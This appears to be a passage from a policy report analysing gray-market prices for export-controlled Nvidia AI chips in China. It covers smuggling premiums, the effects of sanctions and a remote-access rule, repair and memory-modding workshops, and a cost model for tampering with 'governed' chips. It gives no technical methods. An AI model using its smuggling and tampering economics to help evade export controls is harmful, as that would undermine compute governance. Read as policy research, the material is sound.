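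The reported prices leave out demand from some of the richest potential buyers, who stay out of the market for reasons other than price. Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware because they fear American sanctions and face pressure from Beijing, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese alternatives, according to 方.

If buyer A were removed from the earlier example, smugglers with four GPUs for sale would have to sell to E as well, so the price would fall from $120,000 to $80,000 and the premium from $50,000 to $10,000. The absence of large companies thus makes the premium understate what a working chip is worth to Chinese users. The bias is probably smaller than in the example, because some of these companies rent servers from operators who buy on the gray market, and those operators will pay more when rents are high.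 A few also have licensed H200s, which lowers their V for a B300.

Buyers who need thousands of GPUs at once are missing for a different reason. A laboratory might need 2,000 linked GPUs to train a model worth $1 billion to it. Its V would be $500,000 per GPU for the full set and perhaps nothing for a single server. At $3 million per server, it would pay $750 million for the 250 servers it needs, but it can't get that many from resellers who have few or none in stock. The price therefore doesn't reflect its demand, which biases the estimate of V downward. Large buyers who do find a supplier may get a bulk discount from the spot price, but the discount doesn't reduce their willingness to pay.

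State bodies' willingness to pay is the hardest to assess. Chinese public institutions have ordered banned hardware, but none of the reported B300 prices comes from a sale to a ministry or military laboratory. A company stops buying when a chip costs more than it can earn, whereas a weapons laboratory is constrained by its budget rather than by profit and might pay far more. Leaving such buyers out probably biases V downward, and the underestimate could be large for the military users that worried American officials in 2022. The Russian figures suggest that these buyers would be hard to detect from prices anyway, since even a country at war can pay modest premiums when it has enough suppliers.

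Speculators bias the estimate the other way, because a trader who buys a server to resell it cares about the resale price, not what the server can compute. One trader gave the New York Post a forecast of $4.5 million per server. Anyone who believed it could expect to profit by buying at $3 million, even with no use for the machine. With so few servers for sale, a handful of such purchases could keep the price above what any user would pay until the speculators tried to sell.

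## How prices moved when supply was cut

If supply falls while buyers want the chips as much as before, the old and new prices are two points on the same demand curve, and they show how readily buyers drop out as the price rises. Since April 2025, four events have cut or threatened to cut the supply of Nvidia chips to China, but each time something besides supply also changed.

| Event | Reported price before | Reported price after | What else changed |
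|---|---|---|---|
| H20 ban, April 2025 | No H20 price; B200-class server over $600,000 | No H20 price; B200 server $420,000–490,000 in July | Smuggled Blackwell servers arrived in volume |
| China's customs hold on the H200, January 2026 | None | $330,000 per server | Washington had just allowed H200 exports |
| Supermicro prosecution, March 2026 | B300 server 4 million yuan (late 2025) | 7 million yuan (end of April) | Chinese demand for computing surged |
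| American rule on remote access, November 2026 | B300 server $2.8 million (November 9) | 20–22 million yuan, or $3–3.3 million | Chinese companies lost rented capacity abroad |

### The H20 ban

The US government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that the H20 needed an export license, and had relented by July. The natural way to measure the ban's effect is to compare the resale price of an H20 in China before and after it, but journalists seem to have recorded neither price.

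The nearest evidence is the price of the stronger B200. Smuggled Blackwell servers seem to have become cheaper between early 2025 and July, even though companies that could no longer buy H20s should have bid up their price. A larger smuggled supply probably explains the fall. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. Also, many of the H20's customers were probably large companies that avoid smuggled hardware, and others could wait a few months to see whether the US government would reverse its decision.

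### China's hold on the H200

Chinese government restrictions caused the H200 premium of January 2026. After President Trump approved exports of the chip in December 2025, the Chinese government held an emergency meeting, told technology companies to pause their purchases and stopped the chips at customs. Tom's Hardware reports that some sources suggested only university laboratories could still buy them.

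Without the customs hold, a licensed Chinese buyer could have paid roughly Nvidia's list price for China, so most of the $110,000 premium on an H200 server was the cost of getting around a Chinese restriction. Washington approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in the year, according to The Insider, but almost none arrived before August. So Beijing was probably keeping out many more chips than smugglers were bringing in.

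The reports give no gray-market price for an H200 server from before the hold, so how much the hold raised the price is unknown. Smugglers had been selling H200s while Washington still banned them, perhaps at a similar markup. The hold made the trade riskier, since China had not previously forbidden these sales, but nobody knew whether it was permanent or a bargaining move ahead of Trump's planned visit to Beijing in April. A buyer who expected the border to open within months had little reason to pay much extra.

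### The Supermicro prosecution

Between late 2025 and the end of April 2026, the price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million to about 7 million yuan. Sources in a Reuters report carried by The Standard linked the scarcity to the March prosecution of Supermicro cofounder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw.

They also said prices had been climbing since early in the year. The profits in the Taiwanese indictment imply a price of 5.4 to 5.7 million yuan for servers that left the manufacturer in January and March. If that is right, about half of the increase had already happened by the time of the arrests or soon after, and the prosecution can explain only the rest.

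Demand was growing quickly in the same months. Morgan Stanley said that three Chinese model developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, each reported that their use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, was as much as six to seven times December's level in February and March. The B300 is one of the best chips for producing tokens cheaply. Chinese models accounted for 32 percent of worldwide token use in March, up from 5 percent a year earlier.

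The Chinese price rose by 75 percent, while the American price rose by only 10 percent. Worldwide demand and higher production costs would have raised prices in both countries, so most of the Chinese increase had causes specific to China. The comparison doesn't show how much of that increase came from the crackdown, the surge in token use or the uncertainty over the H200.

### A summer of rising prices without a new ban

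The B300's price rose most steeply between June and October, when Washington issued no major new restriction. The closest thing was BIS guidance that exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that this requirement already existed, and that data centers operating in good faith could keep using the chips they had. In July, investigators raided Nvidia's Taipei office, according to Freedom Bunker.

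Spot quotes more than doubled between June and October 10. Neither the guidance nor the raid looks large enough to explain the increase, although a raid can frighten suppliers who never face charges.

Traders may also have anticipated the November rule. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department was drafting controls on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Traders who expect supply to shrink buy early, which raises prices before a rule takes effect. Comparing prices just before and just after that date would miss this part of the rule's effect.

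### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that could not buy a B300 could still rent one in another country. Since October 2023, BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not made clear whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. Chinese demand moved to rented chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and those countries became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

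BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in mid-November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, a group that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how the provision works:

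- The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across a single data center or several that share computing work.
- It covers access through an intermediary as well as direct rental.
- It applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers.
- Exporters must keep records of how a data center checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

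The rule's limit of 12 million points equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The B300 scores 56,000 points, so the limit is about 214 B300s, or 27 servers. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

"Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the license requirement also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

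A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers whose parent company is headquartered in the United States. Shipments already in transit could continue if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

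The legal basis is disputed. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was a service outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now says its 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. Whatever a court decides, data center operators have reason to worry about past contracts as well as future ones.

About ten days after BIS released the rule, Nvidia stopped its partners from shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, and one cloud executive said nobody knew how to apply for the new license, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company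 that had planned to serve ByteDance.

That week the US government also added Megaspeed to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to ship it controlled goods, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, had bought about $4.8 billion of the chips in two years. The rule, the shipping halt and the listing all came within ten days, so no price change can be credited to any one of them.

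### Prices on either side of the border

Chinese prices rose after the rule, but no faster than before it. Quotes in late November and early December were 7 to 18 percent above the $2.8 million quoted on November 9, a week before BIS released the rule. Spot quotes had risen about 13 percent between September and October 10 without any new rule.

According to resellers, the price had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks by early December, so buyers may have been reaching their limit. The Insider reports that Wu, one of the traders who spoke to the Washington Post, said restrictions push the price up only until "a certain moment", after which demand becomes very low. He considered this bad for business.

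Wu expects demand to become more elastic as the price rises. For example, if 100 buyers would pay 20 million yuan and only 60 would pay 25 million, raising the price would cut sellers' revenue from 2 billion yuan to 1.5 billion. Some buyers had already switched to renting. Reuters reported in April that companies priced out of the market were looking at rentals, and one reseller told the South China Morning Post that Chinese rental rates for the B300 rose by nearly 10 percent between mid-November and early December.

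Outside China, rents and resale prices fell. Freedom Bunker collects the figures:

- The Information reported that multiyear rental rates for some advanced GPUs had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. The weakness was concentrated in Southeast Asia and in the rental and resale markets.
- SpaceX reportedly cut its spot rates for small groups of B200s and B300s from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12.
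- The American rental rate for a B300 was $7.19 an hour in early December, compared with $7.72 in October.

Goldman Sachs analysts attributed the cheaper hardware to operators in Southeast Asia who were reselling chips or seeking Western tenants to reduce their exposure to the rule. Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. The GPU rental indices on Bloomberg had not fallen, and an expert JPMorgan consulted did not think new GPUs were pushing down the price of older ones.

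Prices inside and outside China moved apart because the rule cut Chinese developers off from chips they had been renting abroad. A developer who lost access to a B300 in Malaysia needed one inside China, and the chip in Malaysia lost a customer.

Remote data centers supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing capacity, according to research cited in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Indian Defense News, 2026). If China lost all of it, capacity inside the country would have to grow by almost a third to replace it. Most of that loss may not have happened yet, since existing providers have until February to get a license.

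The November rule therefore both raised demand for smuggled servers and cut their supply. Because the demand curve shifted, the December price is not a second point on the early November curve.

### Why the elasticity can't be calculated

Measuring how strongly buyers respond to price requires knowing how many servers were sold at both prices. Estimates of smuggled quantities are scarce and cover different periods.

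The best-known figure is the Financial Times' $1 billion in three months. If all of it was spent on B200 servers, it would have bought about 2,000 to 2,400 servers at Chinese prices, or 3,000 to 3,600 at American ones, which is 16,000 to 29,000 GPUs. American prosecutors say $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in a few weeks that spring. Those servers may be part of the same total, so adding the two figures could count some servers twice.

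Individual shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 for a single data center, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer. So a few large deliveries can change a quarter's total, and a survey of market stalls would miss them. For late 2026 there is only a rumor, reported by Caijing. Some people in the trade claim that Shenzhen has 1,000 B300 servers in stock, while others say the market is full of middlemen and swindlers.

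Even reliable counts would not be enough if demand was growing. Suppose that buyers would have wanted g times as many servers in April 2026 as in late 2025 if the price had stayed the same. With P for price and Q for the number sold, the elasticity is

[ln(Q₂ ÷ Q₁) − ln(g)] ÷ ln(P₂ ÷ P₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes a doubling and a halving equal and opposite changes. The B300's price rose from 4 million to 7 million yuan, so the bottom of the fraction is 0.56. The top is a guess.

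| Change in servers sold | Demand unchanged (g = 1) | Demand doubled (g = 2) | Demand up sixfold (g = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by half | −1.2 | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| Fell by 10 percent | −0.2 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Rose by 50 percent | Impossible | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The same two prices could occur whether buyers barely react to price or leave the market in large numbers. The case marked impossible would require buyers to buy more servers because the price rose.

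Token use grew sixfold, but g need not have been six, because developers can generate more tokens from the same chips by using idle capacity or more efficient models, and they can rent chips abroad or use Chinese hardware. The three fast-growing companies also don't represent all buyers. Still, g was almost certainly above one, which makes demand more responsive to price than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

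### What a high premium says about enforcement

People draw opposite conclusions from the same prices. Semafor took April's server price of close to $1 million as a sign that American restrictions were hurting China's technology industry, and Nvidia told Reuters that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". But Ferreira attributes the continued availability of banned servers to uneven enforcement, and Freedom Bunker argues that every crackdown cuts supply and raises the price, which increases the reward for the next smuggler.

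A premium proves that diversion happens, since no one can resell a banned server in Shenzhen unless someone brought it there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told lawmakers under oath that smuggling was a complex problem, according to Freedom Bunker.

It is less clear whether a high premium shows that controls work. In late 2025, the B300's gray-market price was only 14 percent above its American price. The controls may have had almost no effect by then, given how much smuggled hardware was arriving that year. But Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which could have kept the premium low even if smuggling was difficult.

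A high premium means that fewer servers are arriving than buyers want at the legal price. This can happen even while the number arriving is growing, as in the bottom row of the elasticity table. The Shenzhen reseller who had no B300s to sell or rent is better evidence that the controls reduced supply. The best chips available through his channels were the H200, H100 and A100. Even a real shortage of Nvidia chips may hold back Chinese AI less than the price suggests, because buyers also turn to Huawei, as Semafor notes.

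Break-even seizure rates support the argument that premiums sustain smuggling. Ignoring tax and every cost other than the hardware, a smuggler in late 2025 lost money if authorities seized more than about one server in eight. At early December prices, the break-even rate was between 62 and 83 percent, depending on the American price, so a level of enforcement that would have ended the trade in 2025 would now leave it highly profitable.

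Prices rose until November, though they should have fallen back some months after the March arrests if that reward were enough to restore supply. New smugglers may have been unable to get servers, which fits Nvidia's and Supermicro's vetting of buyers, or demand may have grown faster than the supply they brought in. Supply may also respond slowly, since a large scheme needs a plausible buyer, a distributor and financing before the first server moves.

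The idle chips in Southeast Asia could change this. Freedom Bunker estimates that smugglers could make a gross profit of $6 billion to $11 billion by moving one in ten of the GPUs stranded by the November rule. At its spread of $225,000 to $280,000 per chip, that means roughly 27,000 to 39,000 GPUs. The estimate assumes they would all sell at December's price. The rumored stock in Shenzhen is only 8,000 GPUs, so an inflow several times that size would push the price down, probably by a lot, and shrink the premium smugglers earn when few chips get through.

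The March prosecution could have raised or lowered the total amount that buyers spend on smuggled chips. If the number of B300 servers sold fell by 10 percent between late 2025 and April 2026 while the price rose by 75 percent, total spending rose by nearly 60 percent. If the number fell by half and the price rose by the same amount, spending dropped by about an eighth. Nobody has published a count of the servers sold, so the actual change is unknown.

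## What buyers pay for modified and cut-down hardware

Buyers of smuggled servers pay for chips that nobody has altered. Two other Chinese markets come closer to tampering. In one, buyers choose between chips that Nvidia cut down to satisfy US export rules and smuggled chips without those limits. In the other, they pay workshops to rebuild or repair Nvidia hardware without the company's help.

### Cut-down chips and their full versions

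Nvidia charged about as much for the H800 as for the H100, although the H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly. An eight-GPU H800 server cost around 2 million yuan ($286,000) at its launch in 2023, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechPowerUp. The official price of an H100 server was $280,000 to $300,000, and the server's price in China once reached 3 million yuan, according to TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted*.

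The difference between the two Chinese prices is about $18,000 per GPU, but the faster links may have been worth much less than that to buyers. The H100 price is a peak, and it may date from after October 2023, when the United States banned the H800 too. Much of the money also paid for getting the server into China. TweakTown put resellers' profit at 10 to 20 percent after shipping, tariffs and other charges.

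An eight-chip H20 module used to sell for about 1.2 million yuan, according to *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order*, a December 2025 Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. According to the same story, Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an H200 module, and gray-market sellers were asking more than 1.75 million. Reuters' sources put the H200's performance at roughly six times the H20's.

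A smuggled H200 module therefore cost 46 percent more than an H20 module and had about six times the performance. If price had been proportional to performance, it would have cost 7.2 million yuan. The actual price difference between the two modules was 550,000 yuan, or about $9,800 per GPU. A buyer choosing between them would have paid no more than that to have an H20 altered to match an H200, because a smuggled H200 was available for the same total price.

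The sixfold figure probably overstates the difference for companies that run trained models, since the H20 kept its fast memory. Estimates also vary by task. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* puts the H20 at between a third and a seventh of the H100's AI performance. Even so, distributors first offered H20 servers in early 2024 for 1.4 million yuan, only 30 percent less than the H800's launch price.

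The December report's gray-market H200 price, 1.75 million yuan, dates from before Chinese customs began holding the chips. The hold may have caused part of the rise to $330,000 (about 2.3 million yuan) in January, but the January price was for a complete server, which contains more equipment than a module.

Buyers paid more for the extra performance of the RTX 4090, a gaming card that the United States banned from export to China in late 2023. Its price in China rose above $2,700, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. Nvidia then introduced the RTX 4090D, with 11 percent fewer processing cores, at 12,999 yuan ($1,840), the original price of the full card. TechPowerUp had heard that Nvidia would also limit how much users could overclock the 4090D, to keep them from regaining the lost AI performance.

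A smuggled card can be cheaper than the legal one. In September 2025 the RTX 6000D, a card Nvidia made for China, cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), according to the Reuters report in CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025). In buyers' tests it was slower than the RTX 5090, a banned gaming card that cost less than half as much on the gray market. Some large companies declined to order the RTX 6000D, partly because of its price. Chinese regulators also barred the biggest technology companies from buying it, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

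| Cut-down product | Alternative | Price ratio | Performance of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 server, 2 million yuan | H100 server, up to 3 million yuan | Up to 1.5 | Same computing speed, faster links |
| H20 module, 1.2 million yuan | Smuggled H200 module, over 1.75 million yuan | About 1.5 | About 6 times |
| RTX 4090D, $1,840 | RTX 4090, over $2,700 | About 1.5 | 12 percent more cores |
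| RTX 6000D, 50,000 yuan | Smuggled RTX 5090, under 25,000 yuan | Under 0.5 | Faster in buyers' tests |

Three of the four price ratios are about 1.5, although the performance gains range from 12 percent to sixfold. The price gap depends on how scarce each product is, who may buy it, and how much the performance limit hinders the user. For anyone who chose the more expensive card, the extra performance, minus the value of the lost warranty, was worth at least the price gap.

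Demand for the cut-down cards also changed when alternatives ran short. According to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, by October 2026 Chinese companies had bought more than a million of these GPUs for AI within a year. Most were the RTX 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090. A month later, Downing reported that cards that complied with export rules were running short too.

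Comparing Chinese prices across dates requires adjusting for changes in worldwide prices. The RTX 6000 Pro, the full version of the RTX 6000D, cost up to $18,600 in China by mid-2026. Its US price was about $7,600 when orders opened in 2025, passed $13,000 by June 2026 and later reached $16,000, according to TechSpot, which attributes the increase to a memory shortage. The Chinese premium was at most $5,600 over the June price, but it would appear to be $11,000 if measured against the original price.

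### Rebuilt gaming cards

Gaming cards are too bulky for densely packed servers, and most have little memory for AI work. Chinese workshops rebuild them in a slimmer form, and some double the memory. TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) reports one factory manager's claim that his workers took apart more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, over four times as many as in November. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* guesses that by 2026 factories were converting "probably thousands" of RTX 5090s a day.

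Prices are clearest for the RTX 4090. The parts needed to double its memory to 48 gigabytes cost about $430, and the finished card sold for around $3,320 in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*. A workshop that bought the card at its American launch price of $1,599 would have had $1,291 left for labor and profit. If it had paid $2,700, the card's price in China after the ban, only $190 would have been left, so most of the margin came from buying cards below the Chinese price.

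Asking prices for the modified 4090D, also with 48 gigabytes, varied widely. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* gives about $2,500, compared with $7,000 for Nvidia's own 48-gigabyte workstation card. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* gives 20,000 to 40,000 yuan, or roughly $2,700 to $5,500, which is still less than the official card. Some of the discount reflects the missing warranty and the risk of poor work, but the two products also differ in other ways.

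Some sellers modify older cards that customers supply, so the fee doesn't include the card itself. Sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, charge around 960 yuan ($143) to double the memory of an RTX 2080 Ti from 2018, according to King of Computer Media's *The AI wave and memory shortage* (2026). A Japanese shop charges 45,000 yen ($282). The upgrade adds memory capacity but doesn't increase computing speed. A British company suspended similar work because memory had become too expensive, which suggests that parts make up much of the fee.

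The modified RTX 2080 Ti sells for around $500 on eBay, and an RTX 4080 with doubled memory is listed in China for more than 10,000 yuan ($1,480), according to TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM*. A year earlier, the similar RTX 4080 Super with the same amount of memory cost about 9,200 yuan. None of these cards comes with a manufacturer's warranty.

### Repair shops for banned GPUs

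Repair shops work on much more expensive hardware. In July 2025, about a dozen small Chinese companies were fixing Nvidia's data-center GPUs, mostly H100s, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU and repaired up to 500 a month. Another charged about 10 percent of the GPU's original selling price and could repair up to 200 a month.

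A smuggled H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 at the time, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*, so the first company's repair fee was 3 to 6 percent of the price of a replacement. An owner choosing between repair and replacement would presumably have paid many times that fee. Because a dozen companies were competing, the fee probably reflects the cost of the work more than its value to the owner.

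These shops also reduce the cost of going without Nvidia's warranty, estimated earlier at $20,000 per B300 if 5 percent of GPUs fail and need replacing. If a shop could repair them for 10 percent of the replacement price, the expected cost would be $2,000 at gray-market prices and less than $1,000 at American prices. It is unclear whether the shops can repair Blackwell chips as readily as H100s.

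Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At full capacity, the two companies would handle 8,400 GPUs a year, enough to keep roughly 17,000 to 42,000 in service. Owners have good reason to keep old machines working. TrendForce relays a report that an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use.

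Some shops do more than repairs. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), the written version of a documentary filmed in Asia, describes technicians who salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Tom's Hardware reports that companies have also rebuilt used A100s and H100s into systems for running trained models, but it gives no prices.

### A company that speeds up cut-down chips

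Li Ling, who gave Caijing its forward prices for B300 servers, works for a company whose main business is raising the performance of cut-down Nvidia chips. Customers for that work come closest to paying for the removal of a limit. The company also buys servers for Chinese firms, because it can deal directly with Nvidia's agents.

Caijing does not report what the company charges, how much performance it adds, how many chips it handles or what method it uses. The service could be better software that uses the permitted hardware more fully without removing any limit. If it made a cut-down chip as good as its full version, the price gap between the two would cap the fee. For the H20 and H200, that cap was about $9,800 per GPU in December 2025, and it would be higher when smuggled H200s were scarcer.

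### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has sold cards with a built-in limit on one lawful use. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of gaming cards, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its mining speed without affecting games. Within weeks, the company accidentally published a test version of its software that removed the limit.

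In May 2021 Nvidia extended a revised limiter to more of its cards. By August, mining programs had recovered about 70 percent of full speed, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released a program that restored full speed. The revised limiter worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which ended most of the demand.

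If a card earned $4 a day at full mining speed, for example, the revised limiter would have cost its owner about $500 over that year, more than the RTX 3060's launch price of $329. Mining programs commonly charged around 1 percent of their users' earnings, or about $15 a year on such a card. The fee was so low because developers had to work around the limiter only once and could then copy the program to every card at almost no cost.

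### From fees to the cost of tampering

| Work | Price of the work per card | Value of the finished card | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling an RTX 4090's memory | $430 in parts | $3,320 | Thousands of gaming cards rebuilt a month in late 2023, with or without extra memory |
| Doubling an RTX 2080 Ti's memory | $143 in China, $282 in Japan | About $500 | Unknown |
| Repairing an H100 | $1,400–2,800 | $45,000–53,000 | Up to 700 GPUs of all types a month at two companies |
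| Speeding up cut-down chips | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Removing the mining limiter | About $15 a year (illustrative) | Not applicable | Copied freely |

These figures show that China has skilled technicians, factories that can process thousands of cards a month, and customers who accept hardware without a warranty. The same people might take on governed chips if the work paid well enough, but none of the work described here required defeating a tamper-resistant package. Repair restores a chip's intended function, and adding memory doesn't require overcoming a security system built to withstand a determined attacker. The mining limiter was meant to resist removal, but it protected the supply of gaming cards, and Nvidia had much less reason to invest in it than a government would have to invest in an export control.

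The fees also leave out the cost of learning to do the work. A shop that had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years could start on AI chips in late 2024 with most of the skills it needed. An attacker facing a new security design might spend years and a large sum before altering one chip, or might fail entirely. Repair prices don't indicate how large that sum would be.

Mistakes would cost more as well. King of Computer Media warns that careless work can destroy a gaming card. If one attempt in ten destroyed the hardware, the expected loss per attempt would be about $160 on a $1,599 card and $40,000 on a B300 at December's gray-market price of roughly $400,000. The B300 figure is many times what any of these workshops charges.

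Customers can also check this work more easily than they could check tampering. The larger repair company tests its repairs in a room that holds 256 servers and reproduces the customer's data center. A governed chip that depends on short-lived permissions, as in *5G CATS*, could pass such a test and then stop computing when its current permission ran out. A buyer would want a discount or a guarantee to cover that risk.

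The workshops' legal position helps keep their fees low. Repair was legal in China in July 2025, and the larger company advertised on social media, although Reuters' sources still asked for anonymity to avoid attention from either government. The workshops' position has since become less secure, as Tom's Hardware noted in early 2026 that China had recently begun to ban some sales of advanced GPUs. Chinese law might treat tampering with a governed chip as leniently as repair, and the main costs would then be technical.

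## Turning the premium into a tampering budget

Gray-market prices limit what a buyer would sensibly pay to defeat a governed chip, though we can infer little from workshop fees about what defeating one would cost. Ungoverned chips are still on sale, so a buyer in China can get a working smuggled accelerator for S. Tampering is worthwhile only if it produces a working chip for less. This limit holds even for a buyer who values the chip at several times S, as long as sellers can actually deliver smuggled chips.

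### The buyer's comparison

Suppose a buyer can get a governed chip at its legal price, L, and pays m for each attempt at tampering. Some attempts will ruin the chip. If a share q of the chips survives, the buyer must buy and tamper with an average of 1 ÷ q chips to get one that works, at a cost of (L + m) ÷ q. When q is 0.8, for example, the buyer pays for five chips and five attempts to get four working chips.

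Developing the method also has a one-off cost, F, which comes to F ÷ N per chip when spread over the N working chips obtained. The last item, r, is the expected penalty for tampering plus the value of any support the buyer loses. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips either, so lost support counts only where a tampered chip has less support than a smuggled one, perhaps because repair shops can't fix it.

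Tampering beats buying a smuggled, ungoverned chip when

(L + m) ÷ q + F ÷ N + r < S.

Solving for m gives the tampering budget, which is the most a buyer would rationally spend on each attempt:

m < q × (S − r − F ÷ N) − L.

If tampering never ruined a chip, cost nothing to develop and carried no penalty, the budget would be the whole premium, S − L. Any chip loss, development cost or penalty makes it smaller.

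The prices of April 2026 show how much smaller. Reuters' rounded figure of $1 million per server makes S $125,000, and L was $68,750, so the premium was about $56,000. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.8, F is $10 million, N is 1,000 and r is $5,000. The budget is then

0.8 × (125,000 − 5,000 − 10,000) − 68,750 = $19,250,

or about a third of the premium. Ruining one more chip in every hundred would lower it by another $1,100. The buyer would also have to purchase 1,250 governed chips for $86 million, so the hardware would cost far more than the method.

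### Break-even from July 2025 to December 2026

The same calculation gives very different answers at other dates. For July 2025, S is $54,000, which corresponds to a server price of $432,000, in the lower part of the reported range, and L is $36,000. For December 2026, S is the $375,000 that Freedom Bunker reports. L is $150,000 based on the most expensive American listings, or $68,750 based on the $500,000 to $600,000 per server that eTeknix's *Nvidia B300 Servers Banned in China Are Being Sold Openly* reports. The September 2026 contract serves as a check on the quoted prices.

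The table's "free tampering" column sets F at $10 million and m, r and chip losses at zero. The "costly tampering" column keeps F at $10 million but sets m and r at $5,000 each and q at 0.8. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Prices used | S | L | Premium | Break-even chips, free tampering | Break-even chips, costly tampering | Loss rate at which free tampering stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
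| July 2025 | $54,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 | 560 | Never | 33% |
| April 2026 | $125,000 | $68,750 | $56,250 | 180 | 360 | 45% |
| September 2026 contract | $170,000 | $68,750 | $101,250 | 100 | 140 | 60% |
| December 2026, high American price | $375,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 | 45 | 60 | 60% |
| December 2026, low American price | $375,000 | $68,750 | $306,250 | 35 | 35 | 82% |

In July 2025, a buyer would have needed about 70 servers' worth of chips to recover $10 million spent on tampering, even with no other tampering costs. With modest additional costs and losses, no quantity would have been enough, because each working chip would have cost more than a smuggled one even before counting the $10 million. By December 2026, six servers' worth would have been enough with no other costs, and seven or eight with the additional costs and losses.

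The break-even quantity is proportional to F, so if developing the method cost $100 million instead of $10 million, every number in the "free tampering" column would be ten times as large. Under the same generous assumptions, deterring a buyer of N chips requires a development cost of at least N times the premium.

| Working chips obtained | July 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 contract | December 2026, high American price |
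|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | $144,000 | $450,000 | $810,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1,000 | $18 million | $56 million | $101 million | $225 million |
| 10,000 | $180 million | $563 million | $1.0 billion | $2.25 billion |

A development cost that would deter a buyer of 1,000 chips in December 2026 would therefore not deter a buyer of 10,000. Large buyers are also the most likely to want the B300 in particular, because training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, and analysts cited by eTeknix consider the B300's computing power irreplaceable for training models, though not for running them.

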